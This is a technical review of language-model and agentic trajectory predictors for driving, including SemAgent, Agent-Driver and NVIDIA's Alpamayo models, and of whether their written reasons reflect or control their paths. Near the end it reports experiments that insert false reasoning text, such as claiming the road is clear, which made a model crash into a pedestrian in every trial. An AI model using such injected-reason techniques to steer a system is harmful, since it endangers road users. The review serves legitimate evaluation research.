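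Newer methods learn how people really move. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a separate pattern of behaviour for each goal from demonstrations, including biased and inefficient ones. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) keeps the goal list and Bayes' rule but replaces the planner with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic paths towards a given goal. Anschel and Keren tested the method on real traffic at sites not used in training, and measured how often it ranked the true goal first.

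| Method | Vehicles at roundabouts | Pedestrians at junctions |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 71.3% | 65.7% |
| A neural classifier | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| A filter with hand-written equations of motion | 53.1% | 31.4% |

So a goal list and Bayes' rule don't necessarily cost accuracy. The hand-written account of how people move seems to be the more expensive part, at least in this comparison, which didn't include IGP2 or GRIT. But replacing it with a network also removes the most useful part of the explanation. WoRD can give each goal's probability and a typical path to it, but the reason for the probability is now hidden in about 2.2 million learned weights. Nor is the probability always a safe guide. At the roundabouts, WoRD gave a wrong goal at least 92% probability at 14.1% of moments, which is about half of the times it was wrong. (The corresponding figure for the classifier, 48.4%, is impossible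 as defined, since the classifier was wrong only 36.6% of the time.)

All of these methods need somebody to list the possible goals in advance. Anschel and Keren report that WoRD's predictions become less certain when the true goal is missing from its list, while the filter gives high confidence to a wrong one. A list of junction exits would not help predict whether the cyclist nearing the parked van will swing out, because the cyclist will probably leave by the same exit either way.

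A readable design does have a practical advantage here, because an engineer can see that the goal "pass the parked van" is missing and add it, along with a path, a cost and a prior. This is much closer to a targeted repair than retraining a network is. Albrecht and colleagues did something similar for their merging scene by having IGP2 add stopping as a possible goal once a car has stopped.

It is much harder to know in advance which goals to add, and the published tests are of little help. IGP2 and CEMA share four simulated scenes, and GRIT's recordings come from three junctions and one roundabout, with separate trees for each site. Adding goals also increases processing time, because each new goal requires two more plans for every vehicle that could be pursuing it. IGP2 was already too slow to run in real time in the comparison by Brewitt and colleagues.

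## A trajectory predictor made of language-model agents

IGP2 and GRIT can only consider goals that somebody has listed. Agentic pipelines built from language models are appealing partly because a language model has no such list, and could in principle write "the cyclist may swing out around the parked van" without anyone having defined that event.

In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues built SemAgent, a trajectory predictor made of three language-model agents, to address the lack of interpretability and controllability they see in end-to-end predictors. Their experiments measure forecast accuracy over good and bad radio links, but not interpretability or controllability.

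### One forecast, from the roadside to the car

Suppose a car is driving at a steady speed on a motorway while traffic 200 metres ahead slows for a broken-down lorry. The car's own track doesn't reflect the slowdown, but a roadside unit (a computer with a radio beside the road) can help because it has the tracks of every vehicle in its area. SemAgent's first version makes a forecast in six steps.

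1. The feature-extraction agent turns the tracks into speeds, accelerations, positions over time, and statistics such as means and standard deviations.
2. The semantic-analysis agent writes a structured report on these features. It covers anomalies such as accidents and road closures, the level of congestion, and patterns such as lane changes. Here it might write that traffic ahead is slowing and that vehicles are leaving the middle lane.
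3. An encoder, which is a small neural network, compresses the features and the report for transmission. It reduces 384 numbers to 128 and then to 32.
4. The radio channel distorts the signal and adds noise.
5. A decoder in the car expands the 32 numbers back to 128 and then to 384.
6. The prediction agent combines the decoded features and report with the car's own track, and forecasts the car's path for the next five seconds.

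An automated car's planner chooses the car's path, so it is slightly odd for the car to forecast that path too. Self-forecasting makes more sense for a car with a human driver, which could send its forecast to automated cars nearby. SemAgent's second version works roughly this way, with no roadside unit. Each car runs all three agents on its own track and exchanges forecasts with its neighbours by radio.

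In the first version, a person can read the report only at the roadside. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how a written report becomes 384 numbers, or how the prediction agent reads the decoder's output. (They may have used a sentence-embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a vector, since some common ones produce 384 numbers.) They write that the decoder's last layer keeps the features "physically interpretable" by limiting their range, but a range of −1 to 1 doesn't show what each number represents. An engineer who stores the roadside reports has a record of what the unit sent, which may differ from what the prediction agent received.

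### What the added agents contributed

Zhu and colleagues tested SemAgent on 45 minutes of recordings from the US-101 motorway in Los Angeles. For each test clip, the system receives 3 seconds of motion and predicts the next 5. The table shows the results on a good radio link as they added the agents one at a time.

| Version | Final error, one path | Average error, five paths | Average error, ten paths |
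|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the car's history only | 4.33 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| With features | 2.84 | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| With features and report | 2.49 | 1.15 | 0.83 |

(The published tables give no units. The original recordings are in feet, so it isn't safe to assume metres.)

The features account for 81% of the improvement in final error. But the first version receives no information about other traffic, so its large error mostly shows that such information improves a forecast, and a chain of agents isn't needed to provide it. In *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed traffic to a language model as vectors, with no written report. On nuScenes, adding neighbouring vehicles reduced their average error over 6 seconds from 3.73 to 3.18 metres, and adding a map as well reduced it to 2.92 metres. SemAgent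 needs a similar comparison, with an ordinary network that receives the same tracks as the roadside unit.

The feature-extraction step may not need a language model either, since a short program can compute speeds, means and standard deviations exactly. In *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an evaluation in which open language models captured high-level intent well but struggled with numerical precision. In SemAgent's second version, however, Zhu and colleagues prompt a language model to extract the features.

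Adding the written report, the part that people could read, lowered the final error by 0.35. The effect may be real, since the other two measures also improved. But Zhu and colleagues ran a history-only model for both versions, and its final error was 4.33 in the first and 5.39 in the second, although the two models are described the same way. This unexplained gap of 1.06 is about three times the apparent effect of the report. The paper doesn't give the number of test clips or results from repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the figures vary by chance.

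### How errors pass between agents

In the second version, the extra information comes from the neighbours' own forecasts.

| Information added to the car's history | Final error, one path | Average error, ten paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.39 | 1.89 |
| Features | 2.81 | 1.63 |
| Neighbours' forecasts | 3.15 | 1.51 |
| Features and report | 2.53 | 1.07 |
| Features, report and neighbours' forecasts | 2.88 | 0.86 |

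The full system has a higher final error than both the version without neighbours' forecasts and the version with features alone. But its ten-path error is the lowest of the five versions, so the neighbours' forecasts may widen the range of predicted paths while making the single best guess worse.

A likely reason is that each neighbour's forecast is a guess based partly on other cars' guesses. If one car wrongly forecasts that it will brake and broadcasts this, the car behind may forecast that it will brake too, and pass that on to the next. All of the forecasts would then be wrong, even though each car responded sensibly to its input. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether errors spread this way.

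A noisy radio link can also make using the whole chain worse than not using it. Engineers measure link quality as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). The signal is a hundred times as strong as the noise at 20 dB, ten times as strong at 10 dB, and equally strong at 0 dB. These are the results for the full roadside version.

| Link quality | Final error, one path | Average error, five paths | Average error, ten paths |
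|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 2.49 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 10 dB | 3.49 | 2.33 | 1.38 |
| 0 dB | 4.67 | 3.33 | 1.64 |
| No link, car's history only | 4.33 | 3.20 | 2.07 |

At 0 dB, the full pipeline has a larger final error and a larger five-path error than a language model that uses only the car's history, so the car would have done better on both measures by ignoring the roadside unit. Linear interpolation between the results at 0 and 10 dB suggests that the link reduces the final error only above about 3 dB.

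The ten-path error stays lower than without the link. Some useful information may still get through, or the noise may make the ten paths more varied, which helps when only the best one is scored.

The weakness is in the interface between the decoder and the prediction agent. SemAgent's decoder produces 384 numbers in the normal range whatever it receives, and Zhu and colleagues describe no way for the prediction agent to find out when those numbers are unreliable. Digital radio systems, by contrast, commonly attach a check to each message so that the receiver can discard damaged ones. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) describes a driving agent that handles a similar problem better. If its object detector finds nothing, the agent treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the object is absent. SemAgent could likewise treat a message that arrives over a poor link as inconclusive.

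Making the last agent rely more on the readable step involves a trade-off. The system in *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (2018) predicts a goal that people can easily interpret, then chooses its actions from that goal alone. The goal therefore explains the actions, but any mistake in it carries through to them, a problem the paper calls cascading errors. SemAgent's prediction agent receives the features and the car's history as well as the report, so it may be able to recover from a bad report, but it may also ignore a good one.

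Zhu and colleagues' main result is an improvement of up to 47.5% in accuracy "under low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) conditions", but none of their tables compares SemAgent with another method on a poor link. In the second version, the root-mean-square error over five paths fell by the same 47.5%, from 3.39 to 1.78, but that was at 20 dB, the best link they tested. The match may be a coincidence, since other errors in the same table fell by more than half.

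### Agent-Driver and its logs

An earlier system, Agent-Driver, keeps a neural trajectory predictor and uses a language model to plan around its forecasts. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, took the neural modules for detection, motion forecasting, occupancy and mapping from UniAD. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 selects which modules to use and calls functions that return their outputs as text. It also searches a memory for traffic rules and the most similar past scene. It lists the important objects and how they might affect the car, then chooses a rough plan, such as moving forward while slowing down. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 writes the car's path as coordinates. Finally, a conventional program checks the path for collisions and adjusts it if necessary.

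Mao and colleagues conclude that "the whole driving decision-making process is transparent and interpretable" because the system records every message. They support this with example logs but no test. They did score written justifications of driving videos by their similarity to human ones, but a separate vision-language model wrote the justifications they scored. A later review, *XLM for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), nevertheless describes Agent-Driver as "proven" by experiment to outperform other methods in interpretability.

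In one of the published logs, the detection messages list objects 4 and 6 as cars, but a few lines later the forecasts list them as pedestrians. The language model then treats object 4 as a car. No component of the system flagged the contradiction, though it may only be a mistake in preparing the figure. Anyone who reads the log can spot the contradiction in seconds, which would be impossible with a hidden state.

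Mao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All language-model steps, no collision check | 0.79 m | 0.35% |
| Without the written reasoning about objects | 0.80 m | 0.38% |
| Without the traffic rules | 0.79 m | 0.37% |
| Without the past scenes | 0.81 m | 0.42% |
| All language-model steps, with the collision check | 0.80 m | 0.23% |

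The collision check, an ordinary optimisation step, cut collisions by about a third. Removing the written reasoning made very little difference. The rules are the most obvious way to control Agent-Driver, because users can rewrite them in plain English. But if removing all of the rules barely changes the driving, changing one may not do much either. A rule could still matter in rare situations that don't show up in an average. Mao and colleagues didn't report testing whether the car follows an edited rule.

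They did show that passing text between parts lets engineers replace parts without retraining the rest. They combined detection and forecasting modules from UniAD or VAD with mapping and occupancy modules from UniAD or an older network, ST-P3. The average error stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 metres, and the collision rate between 0.21% and 0.24%.

Mao and colleagues infer that good reasoning makes up for differences in perception and prediction. Another explanation is that the plans depend only weakly on the forecasts. A version of Agent-Driver given only the car's own motion had an average error of 0.93 metres, compared with 0.80 for the equivalent full system and 1.03 for UniAD. Feeding Agent-Driver wrong forecasts would help separate the two explanations, because a planner that relies on its forecasts should drive much worse.

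In one failure, the detector misjudged which way a large vehicle was pointing, and Agent-Driver planned to speed up instead of slowing down. The detection messages in the published examples give each object's type, position and size but not its heading, so an engineer might not find this fault by reading the log.

In closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, Agent-Driver completed more of the distance than VAD (91.4% against 87.3%) but had a lower driving score (57.3 against 64.3). Mao and colleagues could not measure Agent-Driver's computing time accurately because GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers.

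### Measuring the text and the control

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* that step-by-step reasoning in words gives predictors "a new layer of transparency". That depends on whether the words are true and reflect how the model reached its forecast. A few projects have measured something related to whether the words are true, and others have measured control.

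*CoT-Drive* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to describe traffic scenes in four steps, covering the current situation, interactions, risks and likely manoeuvres. People checked the descriptions, and a much smaller language model then learned to write similar ones. A neural network combines the smaller model's text with the recorded tracks to forecast trajectories. On NGSIM, the collection that includes US-101, the error 5 seconds ahead was 2.87 metres, compared with 4.37 for CS-LSTM, an early neural predictor.

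The small model's motorway descriptions scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to GPT-4 Turbo's. This is weak evidence that they are true, because the score compares the meanings of individual words, so a description with "accelerating" in place of "decelerating" might score almost as well. Performance fell by up to 22% when Liao and colleagues used a small model that hadn't learned from GPT-4 Turbo, so the quality of the descriptions seems to affect the forecasts.

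*LC-LLM* (2024) describes a lane-change predictor whose statements are much easier to check. Its language model is trained on reasons that a program generated with fixed rules. One rule labels the lane ahead as blocked if the vehicle ahead is slower than the target. In one example, the model outputs two statements, that a slower truck is ahead and that the left lane is free, and forecasts a move to the left. A program can check both statements against the recording, but this check doesn't show whether they caused the forecast.

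Xu and colleagues describe iMotion-LLM, a single language model trained to produce paths that match instructions such as turning left at the next junction. The most thorough test of control in an agentic pipeline is in *AGENTS-LLM* (Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to edit traffic scenes for testing planners rather than to predict trajectories. A user might ask for a parked vehicle 21.4 metres ahead of the car, slightly to the left of the lane's centre. One agent makes the edit, and others can check it and return it for correction.

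Yao and colleagues measured how far each added object was from where a human expert had put it. Nine experts also made 5,760 blind comparisons between edited scenes, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. Experts are expected to prefer a method rated 100 points above another 64% of the time.

| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human editing | 1042 |
| GPT-4o, one agent | 1039 |
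| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one agent | 953 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, with agents that check an image of the scene | 1025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one agent | 941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an agent that checks the text | 1011 |

Adding agents that check the work helped the two weaker models a lot. GPT-4o was already close to human quality on its own, and extra agents hardly improved its placement of objects. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so splitting a task among agents may no longer add much accuracy. The main reason to use agentic pipelines would then be that they are easier to inspect and repair.

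A test of control should also include instructions that the system ought not to follow, and should report how often the system follows both these and feasible ones. *Cartender* (2026) describes a driving model that estimates whether each instruction suits the scene and weakens the influence of those that don't. This cut the share of infeasible instructions that the model carried out from 53% to 14%, but in a separate test, the share of feasible instructions that it followed also fell, from 62% to 44%.

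### The best case for a chain of agents

Suppose a pipeline like SemAgent forecasts the cyclist's path and gives a 2% probability of swinging out, but the cyclist does swing out. An engineer opens the log and finds the parked van in the features but not in the written report. The engineer adds a line to the semantic-analysis agent's instructions telling it to report stationary vehicles in a cyclist's path. They then run that agent alone on a thousand stored scenes with parked vehicles and check how often the new reports mention them.

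Like adding a missing goal to IGP2, this would be close to a targeted repair. The other two agents stay the same, and the engineer can check for side effects by comparing old and new reports from scenes without vans. Different companies could also build the roadside unit and the car, each testing its own part against an agreed report format. Mao and colleagues' module swaps suggest that replacing one part at a time is practical.

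The repair works only if the prediction agent uses the new sentence, and that agent is still a neural network, probably a very large one. Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Mao and colleagues tried, has about 7 billion weights, while the models in the Wayformer experiments had at most 20 million. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that agentic systems need their own interpretability methods because existing techniques are limited.

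Giving language-model agents a smaller role may be better. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that uses an existing driving model to propose paths and checks each one against fixed rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or going around an obstacle, only when no path passes. The system checks that manoeuvre against the same rules before the car carries it out.

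In closed-loop simulation, the system improved three different driving models without retraining them and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, the vehicle avoided a collision by stopping because the system found no acceptable way forward. The slow language model doesn't have to run at every step, and written rules can override its choice. This method is a form of limiting, so it doesn't explain why the driving model proposed a bad path.

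### A test for agentic predictors

Zhu and colleagues leave open five questions that one experiment could cover: whether SemAgent's reports are true, whether its forecasts depend on them, whether editing a report changes the forecast as intended, whether the reports help a person oversee the system, and how long a forecast takes.

| Question | What the researchers do | Result that would support the design |
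|---|---|---|
| Are the reports true? | Compare each statement with the recorded traffic | Few false statements and few important omissions |
| Do forecasts depend on them? | Swap in a blank report, one from another scene, or a reworded version | The wrong report shifts the forecast a lot and the rewording hardly at all |
| Does editing work? | Change one fact in the report | The forecast changes in the expected direction and by about the right amount |
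| Do reports help people? | Give engineers the real reports, reports from other scenes, or none | Engineers find more faults with the real reports |
| Is it fast enough? | Time each forecast from the last measurement to its arrival | The forecast is still useful when it arrives |

Checking whether the statements are true would be fairly easy. Recordings like those from US-101 contain every vehicle's position, so a program could use rules like LC-LLM's to check statements about speed, congestion and blocked lanes. Accidents and road closures are too rare in 45 minutes of traffic to check this way, so researchers would have to stage them in a simulator.

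The dependence test should start by running the same input several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Swapping a report shows that the forecast depends on it only if the forecast changes by more than it varies across these repeated runs.

Editing is harder to test fairly. If the report states that the car ahead is braking but the features show it at a steady speed, the prediction agent may be right to ignore the report. The researchers should therefore edit the report alone, the features alone, and then both. To find out what the right response is, they can make the car ahead brake in a simulator and record what the following driver does. A large change in the forecast doesn't show that the response is right, because two paths can be very different and both violate the instruction, as *Language2Drive* (2026) points out for driving models.

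*Language2Drive* also recommends locating faults by replacing one part's output with a correct one and checking whether the result improves. Suppose a SemAgent forecast is wrong by 6 metres. Correct features reduce the error only to 5.8 metres, but a correct report reduces it to 2. The fault is then probably in the semantic-analysis agent, which wrote a bad report from good features. If neither replacement helps, the fault may be in the radio link or the prediction agent, and bypassing the link would show which.

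The study with engineers should include a group that receives plausible but false explanations. Kenny and colleagues' first study of CW-Net had no such group. Reports from other scenes would work well as the false explanations. The researchers would plant faults in different agents and record how many each group locates, how long it takes them, and how often they blame a part that works. If engineers did equally well with reports from the wrong scenes, the real reports would not be helping them.

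Delay alone could decide whether a predictor made of language-model agents is practical. With a small language model, Liao and colleagues forecast the trajectories of 12 road users in 76 milliseconds. Larger language models took between 836 and 1,547 milliseconds for the same task and were hardly more accurate. In 1,547 milliseconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 46 metres. SemAgent runs three agents in sequence and sends a radio message between the second and the third, so a forecast for the next 5 seconds could be partly out of date when it arrives. Liu and colleagues' model needed only 37 milliseconds, but it produces no text for a person to read.

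## Driving models that write out their reasons

In SemAgent, one component writes a report and another makes the forecast. A vision-language-action model does both. It takes in camera images, writes a short text about what the car should do and why, and outputs the car's own path. If it writes "slow down because the cyclist may swing out around the parked van" and the car slows down, a passenger will naturally assume that this was the reason.

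Researchers call this text a reasoning trace. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are useful for studying traces because the company has described how it trained the models and released their weights, so other teams can replace the text and measure the effect on the path.

### Where the reasons come from

A recording of a drive shows what the driver did but not why, so somebody has to write the reasons afterwards. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) lists three common faults in earlier datasets of these reasons. Some reasons were too vague to imply any action, such as advice to be cautious. Some mentioned details irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Others cited events the driver could not have known about yet, because the labellers had watched the whole video.

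NVIDIA's procedure is designed to prevent all three. Software picks out clips in which the car makes a clear decision, then marks a moment about half a second before the car's behaviour changes. The labeller first watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might matter, such as a red light or a pedestrian. Then the labeller watches the next six seconds, picks at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list of fifteen, and writes a reason using only the items they listed in the first step.

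People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest in the same way, for a total of 700,000 clips. GPT-5 also graded a sample by answering true-or-false questions about each reason, and its grades matched human grades 92% of the time.

The labellers could not ask the drivers for their reasons, so the labels are post hoc explanations of human driving. A model trained on them learns to write what an observer would consider a good reason. If a driver slowed down for a cyclist but the labeller attributed it to a speed bump, the model learns to cite the speed bump.

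### Writing the reason, then the path

Alpamayo-R1 feeds images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion into a language model, which writes the reason. A smaller network called the action expert then produces the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps:

$$a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\,v(a_t,o,r)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list, at stage $t$ of the refinement, of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, one pair for each tenth of a second. $o$ is the images and past motion, $r$ is the written reason, and $v$ is a learned function that gives the next adjustment. Equations of motion turn the finished list into a path.

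The function $v$ has direct access to $o$ as well as to $r$. Training could therefore produce an action expert that ignores the reason and works out the path from the images and motion alone. (CW-Net rules this out by design, because its scoring layer receives nothing except the concepts.)

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's test hardware, 70 of them for writing the text.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

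Learning from labelled examples doesn't guarantee that the text and the path agree, so NVIDIA added a reinforcement learning stage. For each scene, the model produces several pairs of reasons and paths, and training makes the pairs that score above the group's average more likely.

Each score combines three rewards. A large AI model compares the reason with the labelled one and gives it 0 to 5 points for quality. For consistency, a program translates the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and checks them against the behaviour the text describes. The pair gets 1 point if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise. The third reward favours smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

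| Training | Average path error | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With the quality reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With quality and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

(These figures are for a small version with 0.5 billion weights. The released models have about 10 billion.)

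When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons got higher grades but matched the path less often. Adding the consistency reward fixed this and also reduced the path error.

No person judged the consistency in this table. The same kind of AI grader and matching rule supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to them. The consistency score can also rise either because the path comes to follow the text or because the text comes to describe a path the model would have produced anyway.

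### Gains in planning

In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, a model that NVIDIA trained to output only paths had a minADE of 0.994 metres over six paths. Training it to name simple actions first reduced this to 0.928 metres, and training it to write full reasons reduced it to 0.868 metres. About half of the gain came from naming actions alone.

The closed-loop tests used 75 difficult scenarios in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, where other road users follow their recorded paths. The model that wrote reasons left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for the model that output only paths. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scenario and well within the stated margins of error. NVIDIA also drove the model on city streets without human intervention, but does not report the mileage.

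These comparisons are between separately trained models, so the benefit may come from learning to write reasons rather than from using the text while driving.

NVIDIA has since released two successors. Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, and unlike the released version of Alpamayo-R1, it was trained with reinforcement learning. On 1 June, Awan (2026) reported on the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super in *Nvidia launches Alpamayo 2 Super for reasoning-based autonomous driving*. According to NVIDIA, this model has 34 billion weights, takes input from up to seven cameras and has a minADE of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples. This minADE can't be compared with the earlier figures because the test set is different. The independent tests below cover only the two older models.

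### From agreement to cause

The case for treating a trace as an explanation goes like this:

1. The model states a reason, such as the cyclist near the van.
2. The path agrees with the reason, because the car slows down.
3. Therefore, the reason produced the path.

The images and past motion could have produced both the text and the path, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the text influenced the path. PARA-Drive's displayed forecasts similarly agree with its plans because both are computed from the same inputs, although the planner never receives the forecasts.

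Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* If each step of the trace produced the next and the last one produced the path, every step would be consistent with the one before, so inconsistency is evidence against faithfulness. But consistency can't establish faithfulness, because a model can write a consistent trace while computing its path in another way. NVIDIA's increase from 0.62 to 0.85 shows better agreement but doesn't establish its cause.

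The reasons a driving model writes before its conclusion may also misdescribe the scene, and the path it outputs may not match them.

### Does the text match the scene?

The best evidence that traces respond to the scene comes from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an image editor to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA, another driving model. The new text never treated the erased object as still present. The new path sometimes failed to carry out the manoeuvre in the new text, but the researchers don't report how often.

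Traces can also describe things that aren't there. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. In scenes with pedestrians, 60–72% of ORION's texts included nonexistent objects, compared with 3–21% for the Alpamayo models. Close to a red light, nearly half of the ORION texts that mentioned the light gave the wrong colour. ORION had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained on CARLA data and the Alpamayo models had not.

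A model's path can improve without its written reasons improving. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. A person judged whether each text fitted the image. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the text was unchanged or had become worse.

They then trained a planner of their own with rewards from Pinocchio, an AI model that checks each step of a trace against the scene, the next step or the path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the share of traces that passed every check was 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini judged the results, and Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, so the training may partly have taught the planner to satisfy Gemini. (Gemini did agree with the majority of four human judges on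 87–95% of examples, depending on the check.)

Foutter and colleagues' hardest test added fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 identified the hazard in its text and responded to it in its planned path in 4.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the planner trained with Pinocchio. The team describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes the difference is about five successes versus three.

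### Does the path match the text?

For scenes where a model wrote that the car would move left or right, Manalu and colleagues also checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 |

For the Alpamayo models, this is no better than a coin toss. The result looks much worse than NVIDIA's consistency score, but the test may be too harsh. Many of Alpamayo's statements describe small movements within a lane, such as nudging left to pass a parked truck. If the road then bends right, the path can include the nudge and still end on the right. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would be fairer. Even so, a passenger who read "nudge left" would learn almost nothing about where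 the car would be six seconds later.

In closed-loop driving, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the text and the car's commanded speed agreed on speeding up, slowing down or holding steady. For ORION, the two agreed in at least 74% of cases at every distance from the hazard. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, mainly because the text still called for slowing down after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

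By this measure ORION's traces look much more trustworthy than Alpamayo's. Replacing the text gives the opposite result.

### Replacing the reason

The swaps that would test SemAgent's reports can also test these written reasons, with the images and motion kept the same. Contradicting the reason shows whether its meaning affects the path, and deleting it shows whether the path depends on having a reason at all. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, proposes a similar standard, under which removing a critical object from the reasoning trace should change the path predictably.

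Manalu and colleagues tested four models this way on recorded scenes, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV. The table shows how far each edit moved the path on average, after subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording. An AI model rewrote the decisions in one test, and a fixed template negated them in another. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
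|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 m | 0.196 m | 0.016 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 0.107 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 0.037 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 0.101 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 0.600 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to the presence of text than to its meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5 clearly responds to meaning. Changing the decision in its text moved the end of its path 2.09 metres more than rewording the text did, a difference of more than half the width of a typical lane.

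A false reason can pull Alpamayo-1.5's path away from where it would have gone, but deleting the reason hardly changes the path, and has no more effect than rewording it. This is probably because the action expert can usually work out the same path from the images and motion. In the cyclist example, the car would probably have slowed down even if the model had written nothing about the van. So even for this model, it is too strong to say that the reason produced the path, and the evidence better supports saying that the reason could have changed it.

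Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference between models. ORION's text influences its path, but not through its meaning. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road, which shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps. Shuffling the words into nonsense still shortened the path in 81.4% of steps, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original text.

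In open loop, inserting a reason to brake for a nonexistent car shortened Alpamayo-1.5's predicted path by 0.39 metres over two seconds. In closed loop, the effect built up because each shortened path left the car slower at the next step. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The open-loop effects were three to five times weaker on Alpamayo-R1, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the link between the written reasons and the predicted path, although Alpamayo-1.5 also had other improvements. CARLA's artificial images probably weaken the Alpamayo models' camera input, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

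By contrast, when Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in *CausalDriveBench*, its path did not change. They tested this on only one scene, so it is weak evidence compared with the hundreds of scenes in which the path changed, but it does show that the text has no effect in some situations.

### A model that plans as well without images

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL, with different information. They used about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan with reasons written by GPT-4.1. In their closed-loop tests, other road users did not react to the car. Higher scores are better.

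| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, images, the car's motion and its route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| The same without reasons or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasons and images, but no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| The first version, with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The version without images drives as well as the others, so a planner can evidently score 92 on these tests from its own motion, without seeing the road. Ego-MLP exposed the same shortcut on nuScenes. This limits what the table can show about reasons, because the tests probably require little reasoning.

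The inserted contradiction is more informative, because a model that followed the wrong decision should have lost points. Song and colleagues also mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in the input. In every output they inspected, the model still gave a correct reason for turning one way but planned to turn the other way.

### Control through language

If a model's written reason can change its path, people might control the car by editing the reason. With Alpamayo-1.5, this works fairly well for braking but poorly for speeding up. On a city street, inserting a reason to accelerate lengthened the predicted path by only 0.08 metres over two seconds, and Nguyen and colleagues measured no reliable effect in closed loop. Inserting such a reason did help on another route, where the model kept stopping for nonexistent speed bumps and animals. The car finished that route in every trial with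 the inserted text and in none of the four trials without it. With ORION, inserting text that told the car to accelerate made it brake.

This kind of control is dangerous when the text is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Without that statement, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
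|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
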